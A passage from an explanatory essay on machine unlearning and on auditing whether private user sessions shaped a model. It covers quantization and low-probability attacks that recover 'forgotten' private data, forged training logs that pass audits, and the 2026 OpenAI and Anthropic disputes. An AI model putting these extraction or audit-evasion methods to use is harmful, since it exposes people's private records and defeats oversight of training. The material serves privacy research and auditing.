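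Forgotten content can also return without any training. Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, a step called quantization. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so quantization undoes the change. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Storing the weights in 4 bits brought back forgotten content even in models that had passed the forgetting tests at 16 bits, but storing them in 8 bits did not. No method combined strong forgetting, high utility and resistance to quantization.

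Quantization undoes some unlearning methods more than others. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, with its method, quantizing the model to 4 bits raised its MUSE score for reciting news articles from 1.1 to only 5.8, but raised its score for knowing their content from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose on the Harry Potter books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the problem to forgetting that depends on very exact weights, and reduces it by accounting for rounding during unlearning.

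Reading the model's internal scores is a more serious threat to private records. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters until the models reproduced every detail, then applied five unlearning methods to small groups of records.

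A 7-billion-parameter model trained to forget postcodes with one version of gradient ascent produced nonsense when asked for them. The researchers then picked, at each position, the letter or digit to which the model gave the lowest probability. The resulting strings scored nearly 97% on a measure of how many characters matched the real postcodes. Gradient ascent had made the correct characters the least likely ones, so they were as easy to find as if they had been ranked first. The same method recovered nothing from a model trained without those postcodes. The test covered only five people's postcodes, but guessing could not explain such a high score.

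Preference optimization failed in the opposite way. The model had learned to decline to answer, so the researchers restricted its output to characters that could form an answer and picked the most likely ones. The table gives the average error, where 0 means perfect recall of the detail.

| Detail | Error when asked normally | Error when restricted to possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
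| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

NPO resisted these simple attacks better, but a wider search still came closer to the right postcodes than random guessing did. Quantization alone recovered little, though it had recovered more in the tests on general knowledge. Hu and colleagues argue that this is because private details are unconnected to one another, whereas general facts are related.

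An ordinary customer can't see these scores, but may not need to. Lizzo and Heck used UNLEARN to remove facts in English, then asked the model about them in other languages. The model passed the TOFU test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script.

### Which methods hold up, and what they cost

Distillation into a fresh model is among the best-supported ways to slow relearning. Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialized student to copy the English-only model, and the student then learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Students of ordinary unlearned models also relearned much more slowly than their teachers, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

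Starting from random weights costs nearly as much as training again. The researchers' cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model. Larger values of α give more resistance but require more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. In a more realistic test on a 2-billion-parameter model, UNDO lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, perhaps because the researchers could run only a short repair.

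Distilling a model for each deletion request would take too much compute, so a company would collect many requests and process them together, or remove the data just before a distillation it had already planned. The experiments also removed whole skills rather than one person's record. The work on subliminal learning showed that a teacher model's probabilities can carry more information than its visible answers, so distillation needs separate tests on private details.

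PINT did best among methods that edit the existing model, in a comparison run by its developers. They planted random noise in training examples and tested whether it had left a trace in the model. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, whereas the next-best method kept 63%. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that all of the examples' influence has been removed.

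Certified unlearning offers a guarantee modeled on differential privacy, in which ε and δ limit how well an observer can distinguish the unlearned model from one trained without the data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) measured a lower bound on ε by repeatedly training, unlearning and guessing which data had been in the forget set. Methods with a proof gave very small values. Gradient ascent, further training on retained data and similar methods often gave values above 50, too high for any useful guarantee to hold. The small values are consistent with the proofs but do not prove that the certified methods are sound. Most such proofs assume a much simpler loss than a language model's, and these tests used small images and Shakespeare's plays.

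### Why the weights cannot settle it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a user can't verify from a model's weights that a company has removed her session's influence, because different data can produce the same weights. A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. If her session has the gradient (3, 4) and the other session in the batch has (1, 0), the average is (2, 2). Two other sessions, with gradients (2, 1) and (2, 3), have the same average. The company could leave its model unchanged and write a training log in which the second pair replaces the first. Thudi and colleagues forged such logs for standard models, allowing a small error at each step.

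If a model recites her API key, that is strong evidence that it was trained on the key. Some other dataset could in theory lead to the same weights, but honest training without the key would almost never produce them. The definition by Bourtoule and colleagues accounts for this by comparing probabilities. But the probability of getting a particular set of weights depends on the training procedure, so it can't be determined from the weights alone. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the company ran a sound procedure, perhaps with a cryptographic proof.

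Even perfect removal may not give the user what she wants. Bogen and colleagues describe how a model retrained without one person's records can still reveal that person's health status if it has learned from similar people and someone puts a few facts about the person into the prompt. Similarly, a model that never saw the session about the numb hand could suggest multiple sclerosis to anyone who described the symptoms. Retraining without her session would also leave her proof in the model if a colleague had discussed it in another session. No algorithm can determine which other sessions count as hers, so the company would have to decide.

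### Data derived from the session

By the time a user asks for deletion, the company may have used her session to train a reward model and write synthetic exercises, then trained newer models with both. Deleting the session and retraining one chat model would leave all of these in place. Bourtoule and colleagues recognize that if a company trains a model to combine the answers of its shard models, it must also retrain the combining model when someone deletes data that model learned from. By the same logic, exact unlearning must cover everything derived from the session. A student model distilled from a teacher that trained on the session would not meet this standard, however well the student resisted attacks.

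To find these derivatives, the company needs data lineage, a record of which data went into each training run and what each dataset came from. Without that record, it can't tell which models to retrain. If it used differential privacy when it first trained on the session, the same limit on her influence applies to everything derived from the result, though that limit still allows some influence.

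### Erasure law and orders to delete models

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Gulati and Wunder note that the article does not define how to test what remains of that data in a trained model. Machine learning researchers often assume that the right extends to models, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still in dispute and consider deleting a whole model over one person's request an extreme reading. The right covers only personal data, so it may not apply to an idea for a proof once nothing connects the idea to its author.

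In some cases, US regulators have required companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that the commission said the company had collected illegally from children. But both orders followed accusations that the companies had deceived users or broken the law. A user who accepted a company's training terms and later changed her mind would have no such violation to cite.

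## Two disputes in 2026 over whether private work shaped a model

In September 2026, AI companies announced results closely related to unpublished research that two groups of scientists had shared with the companies' products. Each group wondered whether the company whose product it had used had trained a model on its sessions. Both were in much the same position as the user with the unpublished proof, and the companies' denials left much of the question open.

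### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out smooth can "blow up" under these equations, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof.

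Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had spent about a year collaborating privately on closely related problems. They built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blowups by applying carefully designed forces. Those forces were rough, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. Buckmaster says the pair put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, throughout the project.

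| Date | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | The pair obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity | Buckmaster |
| August 22 | They verified the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker | Buckmaster |
| August 28 | OpenAI began training the new model | OpenAI |
| September 1 | OpenAI heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and launched its own effort | OpenAI |
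| September 5 | The agents found the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours | OpenAI |
| September 6 | Buckmaster spoke with OpenAI and asked about training | Buckmaster |

He asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff replied that it had not consulted users' data. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes his public statement that he "did not get an answer" when he pressed them on training. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

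The dates alone don't rule out training on the breakthrough, which came 13 days before OpenAI began to train the model on August 28. Training continued during the effort, and OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version partway through. The company could therefore have collected the training data before or after August 28.

### OpenAI's two answers

On September 8, OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. On training, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely.

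OpenAI gave The New York Times a much firmer answer the next evening. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system "in any way, including training."

| | September 8 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Buckmaster |
| Material | De-identified data derived from their use of OpenAI's products | Codex prompts |
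| Period | No limit | The previous two months, so from about July 9 |
| What it might have influenced | OpenAI's models | The system that found the proof |
| Answer | Unlikely but possible | Impossible |

Both answers can be true. If OpenAI stopped adding user sessions to the model's training data before July 9, nothing Buckmaster typed later, including the August breakthrough, could have reached the weights. The company could confirm such a cut-off date from its records without tracing any of his sessions, which may be how it became certain within a day. But the statement gives no cut-off date, and the cut-off would have to apply to every route into the weights, including reward models and synthetic text, and to the version of the model that arrived during the effort.

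theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, soon asked why the denial covered only two months and what had happened to the earlier work. By Buckmaster's account, the pair made slow progress for most of the year, working through the literature and improving preliminary results. Sessions from before July 9 could not have contained the August proof. They could have contained the pair's choice of approach, however, and Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else who was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth force. A model that learned from those sessions that the approach was promising might have become more likely to find a proof, even if it never saw one.

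### Whether OpenAI could check its first answer

OpenAI could have ruled out training on the pair's sessions if they had used an enterprise account on its default settings or had opted out from the start. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* mentions both exemptions, but neither Buckmaster's statement nor OpenAI's post specifies the pair's account type or settings. OpenAI's caution on September 8 suggests that at least some of their usage was eligible for training, or that the company had not finished checking.

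De-identification makes eligible data harder to trace. If a training set omits names and account numbers, OpenAI can't find Buckmaster's sessions by searching for his account, but it can search for equations and sentences from the pair's drafts. Some of these probably appear in few other sessions, so the search should work if the company kept the original wording.

The search would probably fail if a model had rewritten the drafts as exercises, and a reward score would contain no text to find. OpenAI's phrase "data derived from their usage" is broad enough to include both the exercises and the scores. De-identification may therefore partly explain why the company could not rule out influence. Unless it kept a protected record of which account each piece of data came from, it may never be able to give a better answer about the earlier sessions.

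### How much the differing proofs prove

OpenAI's main argument for independent discovery is that the proofs differ. It says that its agents also solved the Euler problem without any outside force, which the pair's result needed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by Axios, "Now that we can see their work, the approaches appear to be different."

The Euler result is good evidence that the model could make major discoveries in this field. A force of zero counts as a smooth force, so a blowup with no force is generally the stronger result, and the pair had not proved it. According to OpenAI, nearly 100 agents found the unforced blowup in about 50 hours. The company then gave this solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

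The case is weaker for the Navier–Stokes proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that, according to OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, the company's Euler proof used completely different means from the pair's. It also reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Bubeck denied that OpenAI had prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs, but this denial, too, concerns access to the work and not training on it.

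Both sides could have taken the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster saw the use of a force as a warning sign because he did not think a model would choose that direction within days from the problem statement alone. But two of the official problem's four versions allow a force. OpenAI says it assigned the versions with and without a force to separate groups of agents, so some agents would have started in that direction because OpenAI told them to.

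A different proof is strong evidence that a model did not copy an entire argument, but weaker evidence that it learned nothing from the sessions, because a model that had picked up only the hint that an approach works would still have to construct its own proof.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On September 23, two weeks after OpenAI's second answer, Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing technology, first drew attention as an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found an enzyme system with similar repeats "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

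About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, they noticed a reverse transcriptase gene beside a series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The claimed discovery was the pattern around the gene, since the enzyme was already known. Anthropic does not know what the system of gene and repeats does.

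Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, told The New York Times that he and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had published nothing on them but had told Claude about their work, according to the Times story, which The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which relays more of the interview, the team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that the company had trained later models on what they shared.

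Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. This denial is broader than either of OpenAI's, since it has no time limit and covers all users. It is also easier to disprove, because one user transcript in the training data would show it to be false.

The denial is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's default of using consumer conversations to improve Claude. Both could be true if the denial refers only to the models in the enzyme search, or if "transcripts" excludes ratings and text derived from conversations. In the second case, the denial would not rule out private work affecting the weights through those ratings or that text.

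Some headlines went further than Mestre did. The title of a Turkish news report from October 16, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (Sabah, 2026), calls the affair an alleged "stolen scientific discovery". Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his team's, but he did not allege deliberate copying, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. He still decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

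Anthropic's own documents partly support his explanation. Its announcement says that the scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. But as Bot Mutiny points out, the technical report describes a second phase in which its authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had "mostly, though not entirely" found the system.

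People also narrowed the search before it began. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says the researchers chose reverse transcriptases as their test case. The agents still had to search 1.9 billion protein clusters, but their instructions already directed them to the family of enzymes that includes the ones in Copenhagen.

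The same report contains the best evidence for independent discovery. Yoon and five colleagues, who all work for Anthropic, write that the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognizing the unusual repeats. They link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A model with a general ability to spot repeats could find them without the Copenhagen team's notes. However, the transcripts don't show why the model favored one oddity over another, which earlier training could have affected.

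Groups other than the Copenhagen team also knew about these enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the Times that many researchers knew of such systems. That makes it more plausible that another group, or a model, would find the pattern without learning of it from Mestre's team.

### Why similar results are weak evidence

A company can reach a result like a user's because it trained on her sessions or because someone looked at them. It may also have heard a rumor that the problem is solvable, steered its model in the right direction, or made the discovery independently. These causes can combine. At least two did in the Navier–Stokes case, since OpenAI acknowledges both the rumor and some steering.

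A rumor can have a large effect without revealing any of the user's work. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI heard that AI had helped solve Millennium Prize problems and saw a chance to show what its newest model could do. Altman gave a similar account. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof on its own. With 100 agents the chance of success is about 1%, and with 10,000 it is about 63%. A company that believed the problem was solvable might pay for the other 9,900 agents, which would make success likely even though the model had learned nothing new. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, so their chances were not independent, but running more of them has a similar effect.

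Staff can also use a more specific rumor to guide the search. Buckmaster alleged that news of the pair's progress reached OpenAI and that the company then adopted their method, which OpenAI denies. He had emailed one of its mathematicians on September 3, while the agents were working, but he named neither the problem nor the method. OpenAI's staff did steer the work in other ways, by moving agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and using Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. If a staff member had known the pair's approach, they could have steered the agents toward it without any of the pair's sessions entering training.

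Similar results are weak evidence of influence when these other explanations are likely. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the sessions influenced the model. Because both sides read the same literature and worked on the same famous problem, she estimates the chance of similar results at 60% with influence and 50% without. By Bayes' rule, seeing similar results multiplies her odds by 60/50, or 1.2, which raises her estimate from 10% to about 12%.

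An arbitrary detail can be far more revealing. A model might have a 10% chance of repeating an odd mistake from a user's draft if the draft influenced it, and a one in 10,000 chance if it didn't. If the model repeated the mistake, the same observer's belief in influence would rise to about 99%. Mestre's team privately called the enzymes "jumbotrons". If a model used that name without finding it in its prompt or in any public source, this would be much stronger evidence of training on the team's sessions than the discovery of the enzymes.

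## What an audit could verify

OpenAI and Anthropic answered the scientists with statements that nobody outside the companies could check, though an auditor with the right access could have tested some of them. What an audit can verify depends on the exact claim, because a company can show that a file was absent from a dataset much more easily than that a model learned nothing from the file.

| The company's claim | What the auditor needs | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
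|---|---|---|---|
| We did not train on this session | Records of all training data, fixed before training, and evidence linking them to the model | The data contained no copy of the session | Paraphrases, and derived data that the records omit |
| Nobody can extract private text | The weights, or at least token probabilities, and the text to look for | The auditor's attacks failed | Other prompts, and the effect of further training |
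| No user's influence exceeds a stated ε | Training code, settings and privacy calculations, plus canaries in the training run | The code matches the proof, and the canaries did not contradict it | Bugs that the canaries missed, and facts that many users mention |
| We removed this session | Data lineage and evidence of retraining | The new model came from data without the session | Older models still in use, and other people's copies of the content |

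### Fingerprints of the training data

Suppose the user with the unpublished proof asks whether her session was in the training data. The company can't show her the dataset, because it contains other people's sessions, but it can show her cryptographic hashes of those sessions. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string, here 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string.

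Before training, the company hashes every record and sorts the results. It then hashes neighboring pairs and keeps hashing pairs of the results until a single hash remains, called the root. Publishing the root commits the company to the whole dataset, because changing any record would change the root.

To prove that a user's session is absent from the list, the company reveals the two neighboring entries that the session's hash would fall between, along with the hashes that connect them to the root of the tree. For a billion records, the tree has 30 levels, so the proof takes about 60 hashes, or less than 2 kilobytes. The proof works only if the list is sorted, which an auditor can check once from 32 gigabytes of hashes without reading anyone's sessions.

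This method finds only exact copies. If the company masks her name before training, the masked session has a different hash, and the proof of absence succeeds even though the session was used. The company should therefore hash each session when it arrives and keep data lineage, so that every training record lists the hashes of the sessions it came from. It can also hash overlapping passages. A session of 1,000 tokens contains 951 passages of 50 tokens, and any that masking leaves unchanged will still match.

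A paraphrase of her proof shares no such passage, so only the lineage record can connect it to her. If a program rewrites her session as an exercise without recording the source, the commitment preserves the incomplete record. An auditor can look for such gaps by submitting test sessions and tracing them through the company's systems, but may miss some.

Proving absence also conflicts with deletion. If the company erases every trace of her session, it can no longer check whether a copy returns from a backup. If it keeps a hash of it, it keeps something derived from her data, and anyone who has the hash can test a guess at a short message by hashing the guess and comparing. One solution is to add a long random number to the session before hashing and give her a copy of the number. When she asks for deletion, the company erases its own copy. The remaining hash then reveals almost nothing, and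 she can still demand a check as long as she has kept both the number and her own copy of the session.

### Linking the records to a model

A committed dataset is evidence about a model only if the company trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol for checking this and tests it on GPT-2. The company commits to the data, their order and the training settings, and saves the weights at regular intervals. The auditor later repeats some stretches of training and checks that each one leads from one set of saved weights to the next.

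Spot checks work well against large-scale cheating. Suppose training consists of 10,000 stretches and the company has added unrecorded sessions to 1,000 of them. An auditor who repeats 100 randomly chosen stretches will almost certainly include at least one of those 1,000. If the company added only one unrecorded session, the chance of repeating the stretch that contains it is 1%.

Even if the auditor repeats the right stretch of training, the session may go undetected. Processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, and one extra session in a large batch may cause a discrepancy just as small. The forged training logs described earlier relied on the same tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2022) shows that false logs also passed an earlier scheme of this kind.

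A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for tolerance. It lets a company prove that it ran a particular computation on committed data without revealing the data or the weights. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this for the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and needed about 15 minutes for each step on a batch of 16 images. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a model with 8 billion parameters is 800 times larger. Proving that a particular model produced a reply is much easier. zkLLM, also from 2024, did so for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. An auditor could use such a proof to check that the model customers use is the one that passed the audit.

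Secure hardware is faster. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it ran. If that program accepts only committed data, the attestation could link a model to its dataset at close to normal speed. Google's system for private summaries, described earlier, uses such hardware to run a 4-billion-parameter model, although that model reads conversations and does not train on them.

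Attestation is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the memory traffic of Intel and AMD servers and steal the keys that sign attestations. They could also use it to undermine attestations for Nvidia's AI processors. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their guarantees because they assume the machine's owner is not the attacker. In an audit, the company being audited owns the machine, so the hardware should be in a building that someone else controls.

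### Testing whether anyone can extract text

An auditor inside the company avoids most of the problems outsiders face with extraction and membership tests. She can directly calculate the probability the model assigns to a private passage and compare it with the probability for text she knows was not in training. But she still has to choose which passages and prompts to test.

An audit's result can depend on how it tests for a secret. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), Che, Xu and Yuan fine-tuned two models with about 1.5 billion parameters on documents that linked a secret to an unusual trigger phrase. Prompting with the trigger produced the secret at least 98% of the time, but prompting with the secret's ordinary opening never did. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of the common membership tests detected only 8% to 23% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

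A more expensive test, which compares the model with others trained on similar data, caught the secrets in every setup. The attack requires control over the training run, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce the same result. The attack is mainly a reason not to let a company choose the auditor's tests.

Extraction can also succeed without any memorization, if the secret is easy to guess. Che and colleagues give a rule for how unpredictable a secret has to be before an ε guarantee keeps it safe:

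bits of unpredictability ≥ 1.44 × ε + log₂(number of guesses / acceptable chance of success)

At ε = 4, with one guess and an acceptable chance of 10%, this comes to 5.8 + 3.3, or about 9.1 bits. A random four-digit code has 13.3 bits, so it passes. If an attacker gets 100 guesses and the acceptable chance is 1%, the secret needs 19.1 bits, so the code needs at least six digits. The 128-bit API key passes easily.

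An auditor can also use the rule to avoid canaries that are too easy to guess. In a model trained at ε = 4, guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below 9.1 bits and none of the 39 above it. An auditor who planted easy canaries would have wrongly accused the company of a leak.

### When European law treats a model as anonymous

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a company has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view. Its Opinion 28/2024 held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

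Under the Board's test, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion lists evidence they can examine, including how the company selected its data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model withstood membership inference and reconstruction attacks.

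The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant". A company that reports only that its chatbot refused to reveal private data has not met the test, because refusals are weak evidence of what someone could extract from the weights. A per-user guarantee with a small ε is much better evidence, but it does not cover a person's diagnosis that 40 colleagues mention in their own sessions.

In July 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance on assessing whether a model is anonymous, which includes attacking the model to see whether it reveals personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of direct identifiers can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether that holder could realistically identify the person. By that reasoning, a company that still has the original logs may find it harder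 to call its model anonymous than a customer who has only the weights.

Like the right to erasure, the test concerns only personal data, so it offers little protection for the proof.

### Auditing a stated ε with canaries

A company that trains with DP-SGD has a proof that ε is no larger than some value. The proof applies only if the code does what the proof assumes, and a mistake in sampling or noise can break the guarantee without affecting the model's performance. Auditors therefore read the code and the privacy calculations, then attack the model to test whether it leaks more than the claimed ε allows.

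Older audits trained a model hundreds of times with and without a chosen record. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to test many records at once:

1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and tosses a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it in training.
2. The company trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores every canary, for instance by how probable the model finds it.
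4. She guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in training and the lowest-scoring ones were not. She can skip those in the middle.
5. She compares her guesses with the coin tosses.

Before she sees the model, the odds that a given canary was included are even. Differential privacy lets the model change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so, ignoring δ, each guess is right with a probability of at most

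e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

Suppose the company promises ε = 0.5, which limits the chance of a correct guess to 62.2%. The auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 75 right. If the promise were true, a result this good would occur about once in 200 audits, so she can reject the promise.

She can also work out the smallest ε that fits her result. With a 66.9% chance of being right each time, she would get 75 or more right in 5% of audits. The corresponding ε is ln(0.669/0.331), or about 0.7, so she can say with 95% confidence that the true ε is at least 0.7.

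Her result is just as consistent with a true ε of 8, or with no privacy guarantee at all, as with a value close to 0.7. Another attacker might have guessed better, and another user's session might have left a stronger trace, so an audit of this kind can refute a privacy guarantee but can't establish one.

The number of guesses also limits what an audit can refute. Even if all 100 guesses are right, the lower bound on ε is only 3.5, so an audit of this size could not disprove a false claim of ε = 8. Disproving it would take almost 9,000 guesses without a mistake.

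In their own test, Steinke and colleagues trained an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4. They measured a lower bound of 1.8, even though they could see the weights throughout training. The true value could lie anywhere between 1.8 and 4. Adding the canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

### Better canaries for language models

An audit may find little leakage only because its canaries were poor. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, a 2025 paper on image models, used an algorithm to design canaries that leave a strong trace, and obtained lower bounds on leakage several times higher than those in earlier work. The bounds rose because the audit detected more of the leakage, even though the models were no less private.

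*Empirical Privacy Variance*, also from 2025, applied the one-run method to the language model GPT-2, using canaries that contained tokens new to the model. Such tokens are easy to detect, but no real user would type them. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that are both detectable and plausible. They asked a model to write emails at a high temperature, which makes it choose improbable words more often. The results are strange but still resemble emails, and the auditor can read and repeat them without exposing anyone.

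The researchers, who work at Google, made 6,000 canaries of each type and added half to the Enron emails on which they fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters. The score for each canary was

log p(canary | fine-tuned model) − log p(canary | original model)

The subtraction corrects for text that any model would find easy to predict. The strangest emails worked best for membership tests, but moderately strange ones worked better for reconstruction, in which the model sees 50 tokens and must supply the next 10. When the researchers trained with differential privacy, their canaries revealed leakage in cases where no other type gave a significant result.

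They also audited synthetic text by having the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, training a second model on those emails, and testing the second model for the original canaries. This test was far more sensitive than the word-pair counts in *The Canary's Echo*, and it recovered parts of some canaries. Releasing only the synthetic emails still protected the canaries considerably better than releasing the model.

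Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and they recommend formal methods as well. Results from Che and colleagues show how easily an audit can miss memorization. In a model trained without differential privacy, canaries that appeared eight times had a memorization score of 0.552, on a scale where 1 is complete memorization, but those that appeared once scored only 0.007. An auditor who planted each canary once would therefore have found almost no memorization.

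### Auditing a model after its release

All these audits need canaries in the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for a model that already exists, which compares texts known to have been in training with texts known to have been left out. The two groups usually differ in other ways, such as date or topic, so the method first estimates how well someone could tell them apart without the model.

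Suppose a text's date and topic alone give it an 80% chance of having been in training, or odds of 4 to 1. After examining the model, the auditor can justify 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Examining the model has multiplied the odds by 9/4, which corresponds to an ε of at least 0.8. An auditor who ignored the date and topic and started from even odds would have reported an ε of at least 2.2.

Cebere and colleagues tested their corrections on an image classifier and the small version of GPT-2. The corrected bounds remained valid, though they weaken when the two groups have little in common. For private sessions, the company would have to supply the list of texts used in training, so the auditor would again depend on the company's records.

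### Retraining with and without the session

The direct test of influence is to train the model again without the session and compare. Its cost depends on which stage of training the company has to repeat. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens discussed earlier, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 500,000 hours. Fine-tuning the same model on 100,000 sessions of 1,000 tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over three hours on the same processor. A company that uses sessions only in fine-tuning can therefore run this test many times, even for a much larger model. Reward training takes more computation because the model has to generate its own attempts. If sessions also went into pretraining, repeating only the later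 stages would leave their influence in both versions.

An audit needs to compare several models trained with the session to several trained without it, because even two runs on the same data differ. Suppose the company trains five of each, and every model trained with the session scores higher on questions about its content than every model trained without it. If the session had no effect, the probability of this result would be 1 in 252.

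For the unpublished proof, each model also needs the same large number of attempts, as in the earlier example. If only the models trained with the session found the proof, that would be much better evidence than any comparison of finished proofs. A negative result would show only that any effect was too small for the test to detect. The test also covers only one session at a time.

### Checking a removal

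To verify a deletion, the auditor uses the lineage to find everything derived from the session. She then checks that the company rebuilt the affected models from a point before the session entered training, and that it stopped using the old ones.

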